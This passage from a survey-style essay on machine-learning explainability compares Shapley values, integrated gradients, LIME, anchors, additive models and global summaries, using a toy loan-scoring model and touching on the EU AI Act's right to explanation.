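The choice between the interventional and conditional definitions is harder to settle by better computing. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on whether the user wants to know about the model or about relationships in the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) replies that conditional values are true to both, but still recommends interventional values for a court and conditional ones for a hospital. A feature the model never uses can get a non-zero conditional value if it is correlated with one the model does use. That seems a good reason to prefer interventional values for an applicant who asks what the lender's program did with her data. Shapley values are therefore exact only relative to a definition. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision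 Tree Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021) calls the values one can generate for a single model "far from unique".

### Integrated gradients

For neural networks, the obvious thing to read from inside is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each feature. The gradient at the input alone can mislead. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its slope is zero, so the gradient gives no credit to the only feature there is. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. The contribution of feature i is

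IG(i) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α·(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. For networks in general, the contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).

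In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the right value, although a translation network took 100 to 1,000. By comparison, a Shapley estimate for an image of 100 by 100 pixels needs 10,000 evaluations for each pixel ordering it samples. Integrated gradients involve no random sampling, and users can check the remaining numerical error by comparing the sum of the contributions with the change in output.

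They still need a baseline, and the choice can change the result a great deal. The loan score a·b can be treated as a function of two numbers, with the salaried applicant with a steady income at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each of this applicant's features gets ½, the same as its Shapley value when the features are independent. If the baseline is a self-employed applicant with a steady income, job type gets 2 and income gets 0. If it is a self-employed applicant with a variable income, both get 0, because the two applicants have the same score. All of these results are correct, but each compares the applicant with a different baseline. In images, a black baseline always gives black pixels zero, since x_i − x′_i is zero, even if the network relies on dark areas.

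Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a model score near zero. This helps with object recognition but not much with loans, because every applicant has a job type. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) still called the selection of a baseline an open research question. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four sets of conditions that single the method out within a class of methods. Every method in that class takes a baseline as given, so these uniqueness results don't remove the need to choose one.

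Two networks that compute the same function always get the same integrated gradients, so the problem with the two loan trees can't arise. For the same reason, the attributions contain no information about how the network reaches its output. Sundararajan and colleagues say they have not addressed interactions between features or the network's logic. With access to the internals, computing attributions takes less computation and the results are less noisy, but understanding the mechanism requires other methods, such as studying what individual neurons respond to.

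### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a separate explanation of a model "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the person affected can't tell whether her case is one of them. Rudin concludes that for serious decisions, developers should train models that people can read.

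This argument works well against surrogates, which are meant to stand in for the whole model. It works less well against explanations that claim less. For example, "No applicant scores above 1" is much simpler than the lender's model and true of every applicant. An explanation can also match a model perfectly and still be simpler if the model is needlessly complicated. A network with thousands of weights might compute exactly a·b, though Rudin could fairly answer that the lender should then replace the network with the formula. Whether a simple account of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere is partly a mathematical question, and there are theorems about it.

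Rudin's objection about reasons is harder to answer, because a surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Since age and criminal history are correlated with race, a linear surrogate could use race to make up for a curve it can't fit. Checking the surrogate's fidelity wouldn't reveal this mistake, because fidelity measures only how closely the outputs match.

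Short models also have practical advantages. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms contain at least one error. Rudin reports that a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, accuracy differed by at most 1 per cent between algorithms on a fixed data set, but being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and improve accuracy considerably.

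### Additive models with pairwise terms

Rule lists are very restrictive. A more flexible kind of readable model is the generalized additive model, which *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) defines as a sum of functions of one feature each. Adding functions of two features gives

g(prediction) = s₀ + Σ s_j(x_j) + Σ s_jk(x_j, x_k)

where g is a fixed transformation, for example from a probability to log-odds. Each s_j is a curve that one can plot, and each s_jk is a table or heat map. To explain a prediction, one looks up one number in each plot and adds them. These plots are the model itself. As *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) puts the contrast, the component functions are what the training procedure fits, while Shapley values summarise a model afterwards.

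A sum of single-feature functions, s_a(a) + s_b(b), can't represent the loan model. In any such sum, the scores of the two applicants whose answers agree must add up to the same total as the scores of the other two, but in the loan model the totals are 2 and −2. If all four applicants are equally likely, the sum with the lowest squared error gives everyone a score of 0. With one added pairwise term, which depends on both a and b, the sum can represent the model exactly.

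| s_ab | Steady income | Variable income |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried | +1 | −1 |
| Self-employed | −1 | +1 |

Every other term is zero. Unlike the Shapley values, the table shows an applicant how the effect of her job type depends on her income. Liu and colleagues point out that a feature's Shapley value contains its own term plus half of each pairwise term it belongs to, so the +1 in the first cell became ½ for job type and ½ for income.

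But an additive model can be written in more than one way. Suppose the lender adds a to every cell of the table and sets s_a to −a to compensate. The scores stay the same, but the plot for job type now makes it look as if being salaried lowers the score by 1. Liu and colleagues note that such decompositions are not unique without further assumptions. One can fix the plots by requiring, for example, that each pairwise term average to zero over either of its features, but the averages depend on which applicants one counts. Readable models have no sampling error and no surrogate, but they still require a choice of reference, much as TreeSHAP and integrated gradients do.

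### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, and says that for data with meaningful features there is often no significant difference in accuracy. Practitioners have been less optimistic. In *Ideas on interpreting machine learning*, Hall, Ambati and Phan (2017) wrote that using linear models usually meant giving up "a couple points on the accuracy scale".

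For tables of data, recent evidence mostly supports Rudin, as long as the readable model may contain pairwise terms. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) compared such a model with about 30 others on 300 data sets, and it ranked in the top third of models for both regression and classification. They describe its performance as comparable to that of leading boosted-tree programs. The ranking doesn't show how large the gap is on any particular data set, and a lender may care about half a percentage point. *Rethinking GA2Ms* also summarises an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues on 20 data sets, in which seven kinds of additive model were competitive with five kinds of black box.

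Additive models may even have an advantage when new cases differ from the training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut connected regions out of 40 data sets, trained on the rest and tested on the missing regions. Their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a widely used boosted-tree program (p = 0.006). The test covered only gaps within the range of the data and only one competitor, so it doesn't show that additive models would lose less accuracy in conditions outside that range, such as a recession.

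Sometimes even the pairwise terms are unnecessary. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes a search for boosted-tree models that use few features and interactions. One task was predicting high-ozone days from 72 measurements. A model with a single feature had an AUC of 0.802, meaning it ranked a random high-ozone day above a random other day 80 per cent of the time. A model with five features and no interactions reached 0.878.

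A model that is too simple can also give a misleading picture of the data. In a simulation by Lundberg and colleagues, the risk of death depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the effect of body mass index more curved, a linear model gave increasing weight to irrelevant features correlated with these two, while boosted trees continued to rely on age and body mass index. The linear model was still readable, but a doctor reading it would have learned false things about mortality. This is a good argument against insisting on linear models, but it has less force against additive models, which can fit the curve.

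Additive models do worse when many features matter jointly. The parity of three binary features is an extreme case. If all combinations are equally likely, no sum of single-feature and pairwise terms predicts it better than a constant does. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states that additive models lose performance on data dominated by such high-order interactions but stay competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

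Images and text are full of these interactions. An additive model for an image of 100 by 100 pixels would have 10,000 curves and almost 50 million pairwise maps, and none of them would represent a cat, because a cat can appear anywhere in the picture. In text, the altered trolley problem depended on an interaction among four words. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. This claim is weaker than the one about tables, because a network with some readable parts isn't readable as a whole. The 300 data sets are all tables, so they don't measure the gap for images or text. For open-ended tasks such as conversation, there are hardly any readable models to compare.

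### Large readable models and closed ones

The models that were most accurate on tables may also be hard to read. The model of Dimitriadis and colleagues includes every pair of features, and they found that versions with only single-feature terms did worse. With 50 features, the model has 50 curves and 1,225 pairwise maps. Training penalises large weights, which may make many terms negligible, but a reader still has to find out which ones. Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can handle about seven items at once. Someone facing hundreds of terms will want a summary, which is another separate explanation, with the problems that Rudin describes.

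Individual terms can be hard to read too. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the pairwise maps learned by common methods have contours too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. Koike restricts each map to a single smooth bump. On six data sets, the restricted models were about as accurate as standard additive models and approached the accuracy of models with unrestricted pairwise terms. The loss in accuracy therefore seems small here, though requiring terms that people can follow brings some of it back. Kruschel and colleagues scored readability by properties such as smoothness and the number of terms, which are reasonable substitutes but don't measure whether anyone understood the model.

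None of this helps people who face a closed model. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the California wildfires of 2018. Residents could not read that model or choose another. Rudin considers this a major obstacle because companies that charge for each prediction would lose their income if a list of three rules did the same job. She sees policy as the only way past it.

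## The case for explaining one prediction at a time

People affected by a model they can't inspect usually care about one of its outputs, such as the rejection of their own loan application. That output may also be easier to explain than the whole model, because a complicated function can be simple close to one input. If so, local explanations should be more faithful than global ones and more useful to the person whose case they explain.

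### Simplicity near one input

Hall and colleagues argue that local explanations "can be more accurate than global explanations" because small sections of what a model has learned are more likely to be linear or otherwise well behaved.

Calculus supports local explanations of smooth functions. Near x = 3, the straight line 9 + 6·(x − 3) approximates x² with an error of (x − 3)², which is only 0.01 at x = 3.1. Halving the distance from 3 divides the error by four. But over the whole range from −10 to 10, every straight line is off by at least 50 somewhere.

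The argument is weaker for decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. A tree's prediction is constant within a small enough region around almost any input, so the best local explanation is a constant, which matches the tree exactly but doesn't show which features matter. An informative explanation has to include cases on the other side of a split, and the tree may not look simple over that larger region.

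A local explanation may be good near one input and wrong elsewhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, note that features that matter for the model as a whole may not matter near a particular input, and vice versa. An explanation that was faithful everywhere would also be faithful locally, but a complicated model may have no such explanation that people can read.

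### What the person affected can ask for

Lenders explained individual decisions long before LIME. Hall and colleagues describe "reason codes", the automatic reasons a lender gives for rejecting an applicant. The usual method requires a monotonic model, in which raising a feature such as savings always moves the score in the same direction. The lender compares the applicant with an ideal customer and reports the features where the applicant falls furthest short. The method doesn't work for the score a·b, because the better job type depends on the applicant's income.

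*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, now gives people a broader right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Credit scoring is covered in principle, because systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) from Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies.

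It is less clear when applicants can use this right. According to the amended text of *Article 113*, published by Holistic AI, the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the postponed parts. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law in the Official Journal of the European Union, cites delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. Neither Article 86 nor Article 113 settles whether an applicant can demand an explanation in the meantime. The wait may be longer for older systems, because Article 111, which Eduverse reproduces in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design changes significantly.

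BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, says the practical effect will probably be limited, partly because the EU's data protection law already grants an equivalent right.

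Article 86 doesn't prescribe a method, and a global explanation can sometimes answer a question about one decision. For example, a global explanation of the loan model is "The lender gives +1 when your two answers fit together and −1 when they don't." A rejected applicant can learn from this why she was rejected and what would have changed the result. Local explanations are most useful to her when the model has no such short description.

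### LIME

LIME first describes the input in terms that people can read, whatever features the model uses. For a text, this interpretable representation is a list of ones and zeros that records which words are present. The review "a slow but moving film" becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). For an image, each number stands for a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and a zero means LIME has greyed the patch out.

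It then makes many altered versions of the input, randomly choosing how many words to keep in each and which ones. Dropping "slow" gives z′ = (1, 0, 1, 1, 1). LIME turns this back into the text z, "a but moving film", and sends z to the model f. The explanation should reproduce the model's output f(z).

Versions close to the original count for more. LIME gives each version the proximity weight

π_x(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

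where D is a distance between the original input x and the altered version z, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. If σ is 0.5, a version at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 1 has a weight of 0.02.

Finally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), with L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

L is the weighted error of the explanation, and Ω is a penalty for its complexity. In the experiments, g was a weighted sum, and Ω was infinite if more than K words had non-zero weights, so an explanation could use at most K words. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

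Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the right features by applying it to models they could read. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions on book and DVD reviews, and limited each model to 10 features per review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 per cent of the features that the models used. This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words when there are few of them, but weaker evidence that its weights describe a large neural network correctly.

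Explanations of single predictions can also expose faults in a whole model. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57 per cent on ordinary websites about the two subjects.

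In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures where every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. After people saw explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The shortcut was crude and easy to see once LIME highlighted the background, so subtler faults may be harder to find this way.

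Some evidence on usefulness favours global explanations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) reports a study in which people edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident in its classification, while keeping the meaning clear to human readers. The weights of a linear model trained to imitate the language model on all reviews helped them, but explanations from LIME and integrated gradients didn't. So a global surrogate can be more useful than a local explanation even for changing a single prediction, perhaps because it suggests words that the review doesn't yet contain.

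Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method. First, the representation may leave out what matters. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no list of image patches can explain why. Second, if the model is far from linear even near the input, there may be no weighted sum that is faithful to it.

### Anchors and stated coverage

Readers can't tell from a list of LIME weights which other cases it applies to. The documentation of Alibi, a software library for explaining models, gives the example of the word "not", which LIME may count as positive in one review and negative in another. A reader who has seen only the first explanation could easily apply it to the second review.

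Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) addressed this problem in *Anchors*. An anchor is an if-then rule that fits the case being explained and almost always gives the same prediction for other cases that meet its conditions. An example is "If the review contains *not* and *bad*, the model predicts positive." Each rule comes with its coverage, the share of cases that meet its conditions, and its precision, the share of those cases that get the same prediction. The method estimates precision by querying the model on altered inputs. Among rules that are very likely to be precise enough, it prefers those with greater coverage.

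For the salaried loan applicant with a steady income, the rule "salaried, therefore +1" covers half of all applicants if the four kinds are equally common, but its precision is 50 per cent. Adding "steady income" raises precision to 100 per cent and lowers coverage to 25 per cent. The longer rule's conditions show that it applies only to applicants exactly like her. But she can't learn from it that a self-employed applicant with a variable income gets the same score, or what would happen if one of her answers changed.

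Precision also depends on who applies. If 60 per cent of applicants are salaried with a steady income and 10 per cent are salaried with a variable one, the rule "salaried, therefore +1" is right for 86 per cent of salaried applicants. A lender that required 80 per cent precision would accept it, but one that required 95 per cent would not.

In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people shown anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than people shown linear explanations or none. But the Alan Turing Institute lists several drawbacks. The method must divide continuous features into intervals, which can create arbitrary thresholds. It also needs many samples to check precision, and it may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too high or the model too complex.

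### Choosing the neighbourhood

LIME's explanations depend on σ, and nothing in the model says what σ should be. The loan example shows how much this can matter. Take the salaried applicant with a steady income and the two kinds of applicant who differ from her in one feature. The weighted sum

g = −1 + a + b

is exact for all three. It correctly shows her that changing either answer alone would cost her two points. For the remaining applicant, who is self-employed with a variable income, it gives −3, although the true score is +1.

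The best fit changes with σ if the fit includes all four kinds of applicant, weighted by LIME's formula, with D² equal to the number of features in which each kind differs from her.

| Width σ | Weight of each feature | g for her (true score +1) | g for the opposite applicant (true score +1) | Weighted average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.00 | −2.86 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.71 | −1.14 | 0.62 |
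| 2 | 0.12 | 0.23 | −0.26 | 0.97 |

Job type and income both matter a great deal when the neighbourhood is narrow, but hardly seem to matter when it is wide. Each row gives the best possible weighted sum for its own neighbourhood.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that other methods have this problem too. They prove that eight common methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and plain gradients, all fit a linear function to the model near an input. Their explanations differ because the methods use different neighbourhoods and measure error differently. For example, plain gradients use only tiny changes to the input, while integrated gradients use points on the line between the input and a baseline.

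Their "no free lunch" theorem applies when the explanation is simpler than the model. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of the chosen kind can achieve over all inputs. Then every explanation, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has a worst error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. The proof takes an input where the explanation's error is at least d and builds a neighbourhood around it. When weighted sums are used to explain the loan model, d is 1 in squared error, achieved by the sum that gives every applicant a score of 0. The local fit g = −1 + a + b is off by 4 for the opposite applicant, a squared error of 16.

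The theorem rules out a simple explanation that is best for every neighbourhood at once, but this is sometimes less damaging than the theorem's name suggests. The neighbourhood where an explanation does badly may be far from the person affected, and she may have no reason to care about it. The theorem also applies to global explanations, since a single weighted sum for the whole model must have an error of at least d somewhere.

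In one experiment, Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates a country's life expectancy from 20 features, then changed the features that each method had ranked as unimportant. If the ranking was correct, the prediction should barely change. LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients did best when the researchers set those features to zero, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best when they added random noise. A benchmark that uses only one kind of change will therefore favour the methods designed for that kind of change.

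In response to the charge of arbitrariness, Han and colleagues argue that the choice of a neighbourhood and a measure of error determines the best explanation of a given kind. The question being asked can often settle that choice. An applicant who wants to know whether changing one of her answers would have helped needs an explanation that is accurate for applicants who differ from her in one feature, and g = −1 + a + b is exact for those applicants.

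This reply is convincing when the question is that specific, but less so when an applicant simply asks "why?" and the lender chooses the neighbourhood. A lender that preferred not to discuss job type could set σ to 2 and report that job type made little difference. As a partial safeguard, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the explanation's fidelity on the sampled cases and showing it to the user. In the table, the error of 0.97 would show the user that the explanation is barely better than giving everyone a score of 0, which has an error of 1. But a low error doesn't prove that the neighbourhood suits the applicant's question.

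### Explanations that change

LIME draws its altered inputs at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. Suppose someone fits a weighted sum to ten randomly drawn loan applicants, all weighted equally. With unlimited draws, both features would get a weight of zero. With ten draws, about 21 per cent of runs miss exactly one of the four kinds of applicant, and each feature then gets a weight of +1 or −1, depending on which kind is missing. With 50 draws, this happens in about two runs in a million.

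More queries can therefore fix this kind of instability, although they can't determine which neighbourhood to use. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant samples little weight. But Han and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no LIME implementation tests the fit on held-out altered inputs, so an explanation can match a small sample well and still be wrong about the rest of the neighbourhood.

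Explanations can also change when the input changes slightly. Galinkin cites work that found methods based on altered inputs less stable in this way than methods based on gradients. Such a change is a fault only when the explanation changes more than the model's behaviour does. If the salaried applicant's income becomes variable, the fit to her and her two nearest neighbours changes from −1 + a + b to 1 − a + b. The weight of job type goes from +1 to −1, which is correct because being salaried now lowers her score. The method would still score worse for this change on a test that favours stable explanations.

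### When explanations share the same data

Some methods cannot draw more samples. MAPLE, for example, fits its local explanations to real cases instead of invented ones. This avoids inputs like "a but moving film", on which a model may behave erratically, but all explanations then reuse one limited data set. For each input, the method gives more weight to nearby cases. If the neighbourhood is small, only a few cases count, and the explanation may fit them without fitting others nearby.

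Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, prove a limit on this problem. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound is

error on new cases ≤ error on the cases used + ρ · R

Here R measures how flexible the local explanations are and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for m cases. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, from 1 if they coincide to √m if they don't overlap at all.

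With 10,000 cases, R is on the order of 0.01. The last term is then about 0.01 if the neighbourhoods overlap completely. If they don't overlap at all, it is about 1 regardless of the number of cases. In a simple setting that Li and colleagues analyse, ρ is 10 and the last term is about 0.1 when each neighbourhood contains 1 per cent of the data. Wider neighbourhoods therefore make explanations more reliable on new cases, but they make it harder for a simple function to fit the cases inside them.

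On several small regression data sets, Li and colleagues found widths that balanced the two effects. At these widths, the overlap factor grew at only about m^0.2, well below the worst case of m^0.5, and the explanations' errors did not rise sharply. On every data set, widening the neighbourhoods reduced the error on new cases over some range of widths. This counts against always using the smallest possible neighbourhood, which the argument from simplicity might seem to recommend.

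The guarantee doesn't cover LIME, which can draw new samples for every explanation. For images and other data with many features, neighbourhoods of practical size may hardly overlap, in which case the bound is useless. The bound also limits only the average error over all inputs, so a lender could stay well within it and still give a particular applicant a poor explanation.

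## The case for explaining the whole model, or regions of it

A rejected applicant asks about one decision, but a regulator auditing the lender wants to know whether it treats self-employed people worse in general. The lender's developers want to know which features the model relies on, and a scientist who trains a model on medical records hopes to learn about the disease rather than about one patient. Explanations of single cases answer such questions poorly unless someone reads many of them. If the model applies a strange rule to one applicant in a hundred, an auditor who reads the explanations for 50 randomly chosen applicants has about a 60 per cent chance of missing it.

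For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers experienced with explanation tools. All ten used global rankings of features somewhere in their work, although the interviewers hadn't set out to study such rankings. The developers used them to check that a model relied on sensible features, to decide which features to examine more closely, and to tell colleagues what the model had learned. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) argue that people need more than local explanations to judge whether a model deserves their trust.

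That establishes a demand for global explanations, but not that the usual ones meet it.

### Global summaries of the loan model

Take the loan score again, f = a·b for job type a and income b, with the four kinds of applicant equally common.

Partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. To compute it for job type, one sets every applicant's job type to the same value v, leaves the incomes alone, and averages the scores of all N applicants:

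PD(v) = (1/N) · Σ f(v, b_i)

If everyone is salaried, half of the applicants score +1 and half score −1, so the average is 0. If everyone is self-employed, the average is also 0. The plot for job type is therefore a flat line at 0, and so is the plot for income. A reader would probably conclude that neither feature matters, although together they determine every score.

The line also depends on who applies, even if the model stays the same. In the uneven population used earlier to compare the two loan trees, 70 per cent of applicants have steady incomes, and the line rises from −0.4 for self-employed applicants to +0.4 for salaried ones. Being salaried now seems to help, which is false for the 30 per cent whose incomes vary.

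Permutation importance, the rise in error after shuffling one feature's values, does better here. Suppose the score perfectly predicts the outcome the lender cares about, so the mean squared error is 0. Shuffling job type gives about half of the applicants the wrong job type. Their scores are then off by 2, a squared error of 4, which makes the average error 2. Shuffling income has the same effect. Both features clearly matter, since even a model that gave everyone a score of 0 would have an error of only 1. But shuffling both columns at once also raises the error to 2 rather than 4, so one can't add the two importances together. (When features are correlated, shuffling also creates unrealistic applicants.)

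A third summary is the mean absolute Shapley value of each feature over the data. In the loan model, every Shapley value is +0.5 or −0.5, so this mean is 0.5 for both features. The signed values would cancel and average to 0.

As before, the best linear surrogate for the whole model gives everyone a score of 0. Its R², the share of the variation in the model's scores that it reproduces, is therefore also 0. A decision tree with three splits, one on job type and then one on income in each branch, reproduces every one of the model's scores.

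| Global explanation | Job type | Income | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Flat at 0 | Flat at 0 | Changing one feature for everyone leaves the average score alone |
| Permutation importance | Error rises from 0 to 2 | Error rises from 0 to 2 | The model needs both features |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both features contribute equally |
| Mean signed Shapley value | 0 | 0 | Contributions cancel out on average |
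| Best linear surrogate | Weight 0 | Weight 0 | No weighted sum fits (R² = 0) |
| Tree with three splits | One split | Two splits | Every applicant's score |

All six describe the same model over all applicants, so global scope alone can't explain why five of them lose so much. The loss comes from their form, because a list with one number or one line per feature can't show that the effect of job type depends on income, while a tree can. However, the right tree can be hard to find. Many tree learners choose whichever split improves the fit most, and in the loan model the first split doesn't improve it, so such a learner might stop without making any splits.

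### Rankings that disagree

Even summaries computed from the same Shapley values can rank features differently. Okeson and colleagues compared the mean absolute value, which is the default in the most popular software, with three alternatives. These were the range, which is the difference between a feature's largest and smallest contribution; the typical range, which leaves out the top and bottom 5 per cent of contributions; and how often a feature is among the three largest contributors to a prediction.

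The choice of summary matters because two features can have the same mean absolute contribution but different ranges. Suppose one feature contributes 10 for one applicant in a hundred and nothing for the rest, while another contributes 0.1 for every applicant. Both have a mean absolute contribution of 0.1, but the first has a range of 10 and the second has a range of 0.

Okeson and colleagues found similar contrasts in a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but was among the top three contributors for only 20 per cent of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean absolute value, 0.43, but were among the top three for 34 per cent. In a second model, which predicts the risk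 of death from health survey data, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count had a large typical range. The influence of the red count may therefore have come from a few outliers.

They then showed seven of the developers the default ranking, followed by all four. Five said they would look into the places where the rankings disagreed. One noticed a group of patients with an implausibly low diastolic blood pressure, below 20, which suggested missing or mistyped values. Several became less certain about what the model had learned, and some worried that comparing four rankings would take too long. Okeson and colleagues count the added uncertainty as a benefit, since the default ranking had made people overconfident. That seems reasonable, but the study had only seven participants and no control group. Everyone saw the rankings in the same order, and nobody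 measured whether participants ended up with a more accurate view of the model.

### Explanations as statistics

The disagreement would be a bigger problem if all four rankings were supposed to measure the same thing. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that explanations are statistics of functions. They reduce a complicated function to a few numbers, much as a mean or a median summarizes a distribution of incomes. A mean income can be correct, and useful for some questions, even though it leaves out how unequal the incomes are.

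On this view, a statistic has an interpretation if it makes an intuitive idea precise and the connection between the two is clear. Bordt and colleagues say that simple statistics that summarize an entire function in one number, such as error rates and fairness measures, often have an interpretation. No single statistic or readable model can answer every question. The curves of an additive model show how a prediction would change with a feature, but they don't show whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group once in use. To find that out, one should compute a fairness measure directly instead of inferring the answer from a general-purpose explanation.

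This is a good defence of some of the summaries in the table. The flat partial dependence line exactly answers the question "Would the average score change if every applicant became salaried?" The regulator's question also has an exact answer, which is that salaried and self-employed applicants both score 0 on average. A separate explanation for each applicant would not improve either answer.

Mean absolute Shapley values are harder to defend in this way. Bordt and colleagues doubt that feature attributions have a clear interpretation, because methods meant to find the "important" features give very different answers. Averaging attributions over a data set doesn't make their meaning clearer. The argument also doesn't favour global explanations as such, because two of the methods that Bordt and colleagues consider clear are local: anchors and counterfactual explanations (which describe what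 would have to change for the prediction to be different).

People can also misread the answer to a precise question. P-values are precisely defined, yet scientists often take them for the probability that a hypothesis is true. A developer could just as easily misread a flat line for job type as showing that the model ignores it. Bordt and colleagues accept this, and think most explanation methods will mainly help people with training in data science.

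### Splitting the model into regions

The loan model is linear within each employment group, with a score of b for salaried applicants and −b for self-employed applicants. Together, the two formulas reproduce every score, so a single split by employment type raises R² from 0 to 1. Regional methods try to find such splits automatically.

Some methods start from the curves that partial dependence averages. Each curve shows how one applicant's score would change with her job type. For people with steady incomes, the curve rises from −1 to +1, and for people with variable incomes, it falls from +1 to −1. The average is flat only because the two groups cancel out. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier methods that use such curves. VINE clusters similar curves, while REPID builds a tree that separates different ones. In the loan model, either method should divide the applicants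 by income and produce two exact plots.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, group cases by the features that matter for them. Their method, R-LOCO, has four steps.

1. Train a model to predict the original model's outputs from all the features, and then one more model for each feature, with that feature left out.
2. For every case, record how much worse the prediction gets when each feature is missing. This gives the case a list of importances, one per feature.
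3. Cluster the cases whose lists are similar.
4. Average the lists within each cluster, and use the averages as the explanation for all its members. A new case gets the explanation of the cluster whose members are closest to it.

R-LOCO needs only a fixed table of inputs and outputs, with no further queries to the model. But because it trains new models, it may assign no importance to a feature that the original model relies on if another feature can take its place.

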